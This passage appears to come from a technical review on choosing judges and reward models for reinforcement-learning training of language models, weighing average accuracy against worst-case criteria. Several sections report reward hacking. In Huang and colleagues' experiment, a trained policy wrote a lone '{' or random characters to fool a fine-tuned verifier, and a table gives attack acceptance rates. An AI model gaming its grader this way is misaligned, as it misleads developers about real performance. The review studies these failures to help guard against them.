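Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token. This resembles a judge reading random responses and occasionally answering "accept". They used models with one to four layers and events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

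They compared two approaches. Importance sampling uses gradients to find inputs more likely to trigger the token. *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimates the tail from the fit, without needing to find a triggering input. Importance sampling did best, and both beat ordinary sampling, although the simplest form of extrapolation barely did. But importance sampling fails if no search can find a triggering input.

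Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this loss with one that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. It also introduces an estimator based on *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a probability of $10^{-8}$ can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

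When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the extrapolation method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer choosing judges faces the same trade-off, because underestimating a judge's error rate can let a dangerous judge through, while overestimating it can eliminate a good one.

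Parulekar and Liu also point out that the true probabilities in this test are uncertain. An event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. Both experiments used inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, so they show little about how well the methods would work on text written by a policy.

Another approach extrapolates from common failures to rarer ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability $p$ that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, then predicted the highest probability among many more queries. They converted each $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. In the tail, the score that one query in $n$ exceeds rises roughly linearly with $\log n$, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

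For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The line then predicts 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

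The forecasts can change a lot depending on which test queries are used, because only ten values determine the line. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. For judges, a developer could use the method on a small sample of prompts to predict the most vulnerable prompt in a large training set. But the prediction would describe the base policy, and training changes how likely the policy is to write each error.

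### The lowest of many categories

The listed-categories definition takes a judge's lowest accuracy on any category. Suppose that a judge is 90% accurate on each of 20 categories, and the developer tests it on 50 examples from each. Chance alone will make some categories look worse than others, and the minimum picks out the unluckiest one. With $m$ examples per category and true accuracy $p$, the expected minimum over 20 categories is approximately

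$$p-1.87\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

where 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives 82%, eight points below the truth. The bias grows with the number of categories, so a developer who tests one judge on more categories than another makes it look worse.

This bias can reverse a comparison. In the table, Judge T is 90% accurate everywhere, while Judge U is 92% accurate on 19 categories and 84% on the remaining one. The measured values are averages over many repetitions of the test, assuming independent errors.

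| | Judge T | Judge U |
|---|---|---|
| True lowest accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Measured lowest, 50 examples per category | 81.5% | 81.9% |
| Measured lowest, 500 examples per category | 87% | 84% |
| Category that looked worst with 50 examples, retested on new ones | 90% | 88% |
| True average over the five worst categories | 90% | 90.4% |

With 50 examples per category, U gets the higher minimum in 47% of tests and T in 35%, and they tie in the rest. The developer would therefore choose U, which has a real weakness, more often than T, which does not.

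Choosing the best of several judges adds *selection bias*, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck on the test examples. If five judges are all like T, the highest of their five measured minimums averages 84.3%. If the developer then repeats the whole test on new examples, the winner's minimum will average 81.5% again.

One of three common remedies is to average over the worst few percent of categories instead of taking the minimum. In finance, this measure is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. For T, the measured average over the five worst categories is about 85%, so the bias falls from 8.5 points to about five. But the average can hide a single weak category, and even with perfect measurements it ranks U slightly ahead of T.

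The developer also has to average over categories, prompts or errors of different sizes. If the developer instead averages over individual right-or-wrong verdicts, the error on the worst share $\alpha$ of responses is $\min(1,e/\alpha)$, where $e$ is the judge's average error. A judge that errs on 2% of responses has a 40% error rate on the worst 5%, whichever responses it gets wrong. As with the KL budget in the third section, this measure ranks judges in the same order as average accuracy.

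A second remedy is to report a *confidence bound*, the lowest accuracy consistent with the data. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each one needs 99.75% confidence. If T gets 41 of 50 right on its worst-looking category, the bound for that category is about 63%, which is safe to claim but too weak to separate T from most other judges. Bounds are still useful when judges have different amounts of test data, because a judge tested on only a few responses gets a low bound even if it makes no errors.

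Testing again on fresh examples does the most to fix the bias. The developer uses the first set only to find the category that looks worst, then measures the judge on new examples from that category. This gives an unbiased estimate for that category, which on average is at least as high as the judge's true minimum. U's retest averages 88% because 50 examples identify its weak category only about half the time. Since the retest covers a single category, the developer can test 500 examples there with the same effort as 25 in each of the 20 categories. Similarly, new samples from the base policy give a fair estimate of how often it writes the errors found by a search, but the search's own samples do not.

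### Wrong gold labels

All these calculations assume that the gold labels are right. When a gold label is wrong, a correct judgment is counted as an error. Suppose a judge gets 50 of 10,000 responses wrong, and a random 1% of the gold labels are wrong. The judge and the gold labels then disagree about 149 times, and two-thirds of those disagreements are errors in the gold labels. A judge that makes 200 errors disagrees with the gold labels about 296 times, so it appears to err only twice as often as the first judge, although it errs four times as often.

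Labeling errors distort a worst-case measure more than an average. If 10% of the gold labels in one category are wrong, even a perfect judge scores 90% there, and the minimum will tend to be that category's score.

Error rates this high do occur. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments of steps in mathematical solutions. In another study, researchers collected model answers that had been marked wrong, for use as deliberately bad training labels, but 16.4% of them were right, because the gold answers were incomplete or the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer. The larger test suite in Zhang's programming experiment, described in the previous section, was also an unreliable gold standard.

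The easiest fix is to recheck only the responses where the judge and the gold label disagree, which takes 149 labels instead of 10,000 in the example. But this cannot find responses that both get wrong, so it favours judges that share the gold label's mistakes. A majority vote of several language models may not help much, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models provided about as much information as two independent judges.

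### Accuracy that changes with the policy

More samples and better labels make the estimates for the base policy more precise, but the judge may behave differently on the trained policy's responses. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models graded one another's answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier mentioned in the first section, rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer.

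The pattern held for nearly every judge and in all three domains tested: mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Weaker models often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, which is harder to detect.

A judge's average accuracy can rise even as it rejects a smaller share of wrong responses. Suppose training raises the share of right responses from 40% to 80%. If the judge goes from accepting 90% of right responses to accepting all of them, and from rejecting 68% of wrong responses to rejecting 17%, its average accuracy still rises from 77% to 83%.

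Differences between judges may also shrink as the policy improves. When Zhou and colleagues used judges to filter a model's answers, GPT-4o improved the results more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, but its advantage narrowed as the answering models became stronger. A developer who compares the two judges on a weak base policy could therefore overestimate how much the better one will help later in training.

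Training a policy against a judge might change the judge's errors more or less than switching to a stronger model did. The judges also had no reference answers. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that judges with reference answers lose accuracy in the same way, though they cite a reward model for reasoning steps that became less accurate as training went on.

A confidence interval computed from the base policy's responses does not account for how the policy changes during training, however many samples it uses. The developer can test the judge on a stronger model's responses in place of the later policy's, as *Chasing the Tail* did. But the stronger model has not been trained against the judge, so its responses may not expose the judge's errors that the policy will learn to exploit.

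## Whether the criterion picks different judges in practice

A direct test of the worst-case criterion would score several judges by average accuracy and by a worst-case measure, then train a policy against each and check which score had picked the better judge. Hardly anyone has done this, and most experiments test only whether average accuracy predicts the outcome of training. When it predicts badly, developers need a different criterion, but a worst-case measure might do no better.

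Hu and colleagues' theorem shows that when the criterion uses a KL budget and each verdict is either right or wrong, it ranks judges the same way as average accuracy, apart from ties, unless the prompts are fixed. This version of the criterion therefore needs no experiment.

### Reward models that differ by label noise

Wen and colleagues tested average accuracy under favourable conditions. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same preference pairs, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as judges, giving 90 combinations. They measured each judge's ranking accuracy on RewardBench prompts, then optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against that judge. The outcome was the policy's gain in gold score divided by the gain from optimizing the gold score directly.

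Accuracy predicted these outcomes fairly well. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 with best-of-1280 and 0.61 with PPO, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues also averaged 1 divided by the rank of the policy that the most accurate judge produced. This average is 1 if that policy is always the best and 0.5 if it is always second best. It was 0.63 with best-of-n and 0.52 with PPO, so a developer who always picked the most accurate judge would often have missed the best one.

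Their theory shows when average accuracy would be enough. In the model of independent normal noise from the first section, let the gold score have variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the noise $\sigma^2$. The share of the judge's score gain that is real then depends only on its ranking accuracy $a$:

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

A judge with 75% accuracy yields half the gain it measures, and one with 90% accuracy yields 90% of it. Under these assumptions, the more accurate judge is always the better reward. In the best-of-n experiments, however, results for some judges were far from this curve. Quality levelled off and hardly fell under any judge with one gold standard, but it dropped noticeably under nearly every judge with another, although the judges' accuracies were similar. Independent noise cannot make quality fall, so some of these judges also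 had systematic errors.

### Which test responses predict best

Wen and colleagues then varied the test set, which bears more directly on tail accuracy. They sorted responses by gold score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Under best-of-n, outcomes were best predicted by accuracy on pairs with the better response from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. Under PPO, they were best predicted by accuracy on pairs with the better response from near the top and the worse one from the middle. PPO moves the policy further, so the judge compares good responses for more of the run.

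This supports the advice in *Chasing the Tail* to test judges on high-quality responses. But Wen and colleagues ranked responses by the gold score, not the judge's own score, so they didn't test tail accuracy.

Sampling the test responses from the policy did not reliably help. With best-of-n, the correlation was 0.64 on the policy's own responses and 0.75 on responses from RewardBench's original mixture of models. With PPO, it was 0.65 and 0.61, and the standard deviations were about 0.04 throughout. This seems to contradict the argument that a judge's accuracy depends on which policy it grades, but random label flips probably make a judge worse on every model's responses alike, so these ten judges may have had few weaknesses specific to one policy.

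Under PPO, the prompts mattered more than the responses did. A judge's accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on those prompts under best-of-n, but 0.15 under PPO. This is probably because PPO, unlike best-of-n, can spread a habit from one kind of prompt to another. A judge's lowest accuracy across prompt categories may therefore not show where the trained policy will do badly.

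Small differences between these correlations mean little. In a separate experiment with the same ten judges and no KL penalty, the correlation under PPO was 0.48 instead of 0.61. A penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.67, which fits the idea that average accuracy predicts better when the policy stays closer to its starting point. But with the penalty, the most accurate judge produced the best policy less often.

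### Reward models that developers actually use

Public reward models differ in their training data, architecture and biases as well as in noise, and their average accuracy predicts much less about the results of training with them. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, which had a wide range of benchmark scores. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO, and ran each combination three times, for 156 runs in all. Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold scores. The Spearman correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

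Harm-aware accuracy, the variant from the second section that ignores a misranking if the worse response scores below the policy's average, usually predicted better. Choosing the judge with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually led to lower regret, which Shang and colleagues define as the percentage of the best judge's gain that is lost by using the chosen judge. If training with the best judge raises quality by 2 points and training with the chosen one raises it by 1.5, the regret is 25%. The pattern was similar on another dataset, with another gold reward model, and when a GPT model compared the trained policies' responses.

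But the correlation for harm-aware accuracy also stayed below 0.4. Harm-aware accuracy uses information about the policy, but it is still an average over pairs. It doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on its worst category or on the responses it scores highest. The experiment therefore shows that developers need something better than ranking accuracy, and that removing some harmless errors from the count is only a small improvement.

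Weighting each pair by the probability of its responses did not consistently help, but this was a weak test of the idea. Shang and colleagues replaced each response's probability with an average per token to avoid favouring short responses. Suppose two responses are each 500 tokens long, and a typical token has probability 0.9 in one and 0.8 in the other. The first response is more than $10^{25}$ times as probable, but its weight is only 1.125 times as large. A response that the policy often writes can therefore get almost the same weight as one that it will never write.

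Higher accuracy can even go with worse policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to give relevant, factual and complete answers to questions. The language models did better when trained with moderately accurate reward models than with highly accurate ones. This study, too, tested only average accuracy. Shang and colleagues' theory may explain the result, because it shows that some errors speed up learning.

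### A test of the weakest categories

An older experiment compared a worst-category score with an average. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked their new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), against votes from real users. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the base policy wrote 16 responses. The response the reward model ranked highest became the preferred response, and one chosen at random from its ranking became the rejected response. The researchers then put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

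PPE has 12 metrics, of which seven compare a reward model with human preferences and five with verifiably correct answers. PPE's overall correlation with the users' votes was 0.77. Simple ranking accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. Two metrics that compare a reward model's overall ranking of 20 language models with the human ranking had almost no correlation with the votes. Among the correctness metrics, AUC did best. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, although all nine reward models were among the better ones on that benchmark.

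To compare averages with minimums, Frick and colleagues divided the human preference data into prompt categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy questions. They rescaled the reward models' scores in each category to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a hard category would not always supply the minimum. They then summarized each reward model by a quantile of its category scores, varying the quantile from the minimum to the maximum. Lower quantiles predicted the votes better for nearly every metric, and for accuracy the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end.

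That is weak evidence for a worst-category criterion. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.29 to 0.96, so 0.80 and 0.77 are indistinguishable. Frick and colleagues compared the quantiles after collecting the votes. The same trend appeared in several metrics, but these all use the same reward models and data.

A second comparison uses the published correctness scores. The table gives each reward model's average accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones across five benchmarks, its accuracy on its worst benchmark, and the Arena score of the policy trained on it. Before training, the policy's Arena score was 1178.

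| Reward model | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 59% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 55% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 55% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 53% | 1173 |
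| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 57% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 49% | 1172 |

The Spearman correlation with the Arena score is 0.44 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. Athene-RM-70B scores highest on both and produced the best policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward has the lowest minimum because it was worse than chance on programming problems, yet it produced the third-best policy. Users of a chat website may care little about programming errors, so the developer has to choose categories that match what they want from the policy.

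Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit any domain in which a reward model is weak. But their categories describe prompts, which a policy cannot choose. The training method also limited exploitation. The preferred responses were the best of 16 from the base policy, a selection that diverges from that policy by at most 1.8 nats, and the reward models never scored new responses from the policy as it trained. Long reinforcement learning runs would be a harder test of the reward models' worst errors.

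### The verifier that became more accurate and less safe

The clearest evidence against choosing a judge by average accuracy comes from answer verifiers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language model regraded the answers the checker rejected. One of the language models they used was R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which they made by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples of correct grading.

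The table compares the models on answers that the rules had rejected. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that are accepted. The attack columns give the share of 471 problems on which the model accepted a response with no solution in it. One averages this share over 13 kinds of response, and the other gives it for the kind the model accepted most often. The last column gives the trained policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

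| Second-stage model | Precision | Recall | Attacks, average | Attacks, worst kind | Policy exploited it | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | – | – | No | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | 25.5% | No | 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | 35.0% | Yes | 55.6 |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | 28.5% | No | 57.0 |
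| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | 1.1% | No | – |

Fine-tuning improved precision and recall but made the verifier easier to fool. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward jumped, while the reward that GPT-4o would have given fell steeply. The policy was writing a lone "{" or long strings of random characters. The best-checkpoint score understates the damage, because the policy collapsed afterwards. The result was the same on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, a harder set of mathematics problems, the policy scored 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier, 58.7 with the rules alone and 60.6 with General-Verifier. On science questions, it scored 35.9, 41.4 and 45.0 in the same order, compared with 36.4 before training.

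The exploited verifier ranks last in both attack columns, so a worst-case score would have correctly placed it below its base model, which average accuracy did not. Lyu and colleagues found the same reversal between these two models when they seeded hacking strings into a smaller policy. This doesn't show that average accuracy would have led a developer to a bad choice from the whole list, because the policy exploited neither of the two verifiers with the highest precision, General-Verifier and xVerify-3B.

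The reversal is also smaller than it looks. Since the rules settle most answers, the two-stage judges built on the fine-tuned verifier and on its base model were almost equally accurate overall. On DeepscaleR, the main training set, the judge with the fine-tuned verifier had 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall, and the judge with the base model had 98.6% and 96.8%. The comparison with rules alone on Skywork-OR1 is a clearer reversal. Adding the fine-tuned verifier raised recall from 88% to 93% and lowered precision from 99% to 96%. This is an improvement by most ways of averaging the two, but it led to a worse policy.

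The attack scores also did not predict the result in advance, because Huang and colleagues designed the 13 attacks after they had seen what the policy exploited. The rates for individual attacks explain the outcome poorly too. The base model accepted random characters on 20.8% of problems and the fine-tuned verifier on only 10.6%, yet only the fine-tuned verifier was exploited by a policy that wrote them. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the base model's errors. Differences in exposure might also explain the outcome, but the researchers did not measure propensities.

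xVerify is *discriminative*, which here means that it gives its verdict directly, without first writing out its reasoning. The other models in the table write out their reasoning, and Huang and colleagues argue that a response can steer that text. They trained a policy against xVerify-3B to test this, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy reached 21.7 on AIME 2024, a competition test, while the policies trained with the other judges in the table scored between 15.3 and 20.4. A single run with one discriminative model, twice the size of the others, can't show that the output format made the difference. Lyu and colleagues' policies also failed to exploit xVerify-0.5B, which is smaller than any of them.

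A worst-case ranking also depends heavily on the list of attacks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B was the most robust of 12 general-purpose language models, accepting 1.2% of attacks on average. In Zhao and colleagues' test, which used a different list of attacks and different prompts and questions, the same model accepted 66.8%. A developer would have chosen this judge based on the first set of results and rejected it based on the second.

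### Where ordinary accuracy picked the safer judge

Wang reports the strongest evidence for an average measure. He trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judges were general-purpose language models that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no. He tested twelve combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

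For each combination, Wang fixed an acceptance threshold before training so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. He then tracked the false-positive rate and expressed its rise as a share of the possible rise:

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, $h$ is 0.81. The average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150 measures how deeply the policy exploits the judge. These are the results for the smaller policy:

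| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before training | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 0.98 |

Over all 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval treats combinations that share a judge or a policy as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. A developer who chose the judge with the highest AUC would have picked Qwen2.5-7B, which both policies exploited least. The smaller policy started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems. After 150 steps, it was still at 33% with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge but had fallen to 2% with OLMo-2-1B.

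The best judge only avoided harm. No judge raised either policy's average held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any evaluation. Training on the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges limited the gain at least for that policy. AUC was also unreliable for comparing similar judges from different families. For the larger policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B had AUCs of 0.702 and 0.697 but depths of 0.98 and 0.80.

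Wang also ran one of the few blind tests of scores computed before training, comparing eight candidate predictors with three baselines, including AUC, on eight of the combinations. Several candidates probed a particular weakness, so they were the closest the experiment came to a category test. They did worse than AUC, whose correlation with depth was 0.76 (with signs adjusted so that higher is better). The correlation was 0.57 for the ability to notice a wrong last step and 0.60 for a count of false positives on rewritten answers. The calibration slope, which measures how quickly the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's score, did best at 0.95.

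He then locked this predictor and its fitted line with a cryptographic hash, so that any change would be detectable, and trained the smaller policy against three new judges. The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three. AUC's predictions of depth were also off by half as much, 0.095 against 0.188. With only three judges, a random predictor gets the full order right one time in six, so Wang calls the test inconclusive. The result still shows why the choice of criterion needs a blind test, because the calibration slope had clearly predicted best on the first eight combinations but did worse than AUC on the new judges.

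These results may differ from Huang and colleagues' because the policies exploited different kinds of error. Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with a mistake, such as a wrong final sum, rather than odd strings. The judges already accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers before training. An ordinary test set contains many such answers, so AUC measured the weakness that training would exploit. By contrast, the policy that exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B used responses nearly absent from the test set. Wang also limits his conclusion to judges not fine-tuned for grading.

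### Accuracy can mislead for other reasons

Rankings can also differ because some rewards give the policy more information than others, regardless of their worst-case errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge the same and changed only its scoring format. The judge checked each response against a rubric, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. The policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, answered medical and scientific questions, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them after training.

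Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, ratings would come out ahead in at least 10 of them 23% of the time. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, although they lowered that judge's accuracy in all four settings tested. In three of those seven, the gain was larger than the sum of the two standard deviations.

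The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. They reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. If six responses in a group of eight score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy gets no signal about which of those six is best. Arunkumar and colleagues' judge that checked only the final decision failed for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues computed no worst-case score, and one would not have detected this problem. Their other changes give less reason to distrust average accuracy. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policies in 12 of 16. Grading all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and led to better policies in only six of 16 comparisons. They also used judges to pick the best of up to 40 responses. The selected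 responses kept improving on average as the number grew, so the judges' rarest errors did not yet matter at that level of selection.

### When the rankings differ

When judges of the same kind differ greatly in ordinary accuracy, the more accurate one is usually better, as in Wen and colleagues' and Wang's experiments. Average and worst-case criteria are most likely to disagree when the judges have similar average accuracy, the errors that training exploits are rare in the base policy's output, and training is long or strong enough for the policy to find them. Fine-tuning a judge on ordinary answers can create these conditions, because it improves the accuracy that developers measure but gives them no information about unusual responses. Similarly, in Egashira and colleagues' controlled experiments with artificial checkers, the initial false-positive rate did little to predict which policies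 would collapse.

There is little evidence that worst-case and average accuracy favor different judges among those developers would realistically use. Two research groups found that a policy exploited the more accurate of two judges far more readily than the less accurate one, but both used the same pair, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and its base model. Huang and colleagues' comparisons with rules alone add a second kind of example. Frick and colleagues tested a worst-category score under the weakest kind of training pressure and found a difference too small to interpret. Lyu and colleagues did not use their exposure score to choose a judge and then measure the quality of the resulting policy. Nobody has yet shown that choosing among real judges by a worst-case score gives a better policy than choosing by average accuracy.

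The missing experiment would go as follows:

1. Collect judges with similar average accuracy but different training data and formats.
2. Before any training, compute each judge's average accuracy, its accuracy under best-of-n with a large $n$, its lowest accuracy over categories of response, and its highest exposure on the base policy.
3. Record which judge each score would choose, and lock the predictions as Wang did.
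4. Train the same policy against every judge with several seeds and the same prompts and settings.
5. Compare the final gold quality of the chosen judges' policies, that is, the regret of each criterion.

The main difficulty is having too few judges. If 13 judges give a correlation of 0.6 between a score and the outcome, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.87. With 30 judges, it runs from 0.31 to 0.79. Regret is a more useful measure for a developer who will train against only one judge, but each policy provides only one choice of judge, so measuring regret also requires several policies.

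Part of the work could use existing runs, since Shang and colleagues already have the training outcomes for 13 reward models and four policies. Computing best-of-n accuracy and worst-category scores for those reward models would need only samples from the four base policies, scored by each reward model and by ArmoRM. This could not replace a blind test because the outcomes are already known, but it would show whether the worst-case scores are worth testing on new judges.

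## What a worst-case criterion leaves out

A judge that rejects every response has a false-positive rate of zero in every category, so a search for wrong responses that it accepts will never find one. A developer who ranked judges by that rate would put it first, but training with it would leave the policy unchanged, because GRPO learns nothing from identical rewards.

Ordinary accuracy can also miss the problem with this judge. On prompts that the base policy answers correctly 10% of the time, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. Some definitions in the second section do catch the problem. Under a KL budget, the worst policy shifts towards correct responses, which the judge always rejects, so the judge's accuracy falls to zero at 2.3 nats. Best-of-n gives it 10%, because every response ties. But its exposure is zero, the best possible value. As argued in the fifth section,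 false rejections deserve less weight than they get under a KL budget, but giving them no weight gives this judge a perfect score.

Real judges can come close to rejecting everything. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built from several language-model agents that discuss whether a proposed research idea is right. Without the agent that makes the final decision, the judge accepted no wrong ideas but only 3.3% of the right ones. If a quarter of a policy's responses were right, such a judge would reject every response in 94% of groups of eight, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

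### Scores that separate the policy's responses

A judge can rank every response correctly and still teach very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to the *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores over the responses that the policy currently writes:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

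Reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Suppose half of the base policy's responses are right. Judge X scores right responses 1 and wrong ones 0. Judge Y scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and gives extreme scores only to nonsense that the policy never writes. Both have 100% ranking accuracy on the policy's responses, but their reward variances are 0.25 and 0.0001. If a single right response makes up half the output, then in Shang and colleagues' equation from the fifth section, its logit would grow at a rate of 0.25 under X and 0.005 under Y, which is 50 times slower.

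Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. This holds whether the judge or the gold label measures the reward. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks with the variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, so they also showed that the higher derivatives of the training objective shrink, which keeps the policy near its starting point for longer. The bound differs by a factor of about 14 between X and Y.

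A second theorem uses a simplified policy in which every response has its own logit. For any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate judge and fast with one that orders almost no pairs correctly. The inaccurate judge works because it scores one very good response far above all the others.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the initial policy and from other models. They made a sixth reward by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order. All six had scores on the same overall scale. They used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each one, and against the gold reward.

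| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a half-and-half mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

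The compressed judge raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate judges. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even training on the gold reward did worse than training on one of its imitations. The gain in gold score after one epoch had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both sets of responses. These correlations come from a handful of judges, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to raise the gold score, so the negative sign means little.

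The advantage of high variance is also temporary. With further training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges and could fall. Among four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance for every policy raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold score as much. A high-variance reward can change the policy quickly, but the changes may not be useful if the reward is inaccurate.

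GRPO removes part of the problem, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation and would treat X and Y alike. But it also magnifies noise in Y's scores 50 times more than noise in X's. A random error of 0.05 would hardly matter for X but would swamp Y's gap of 0.02. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions carry over to GRPO. They also proved that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A developer who compares judges by best-of-n therefore won't detect the problem with a judge like Y.

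### The signal that survives random errors

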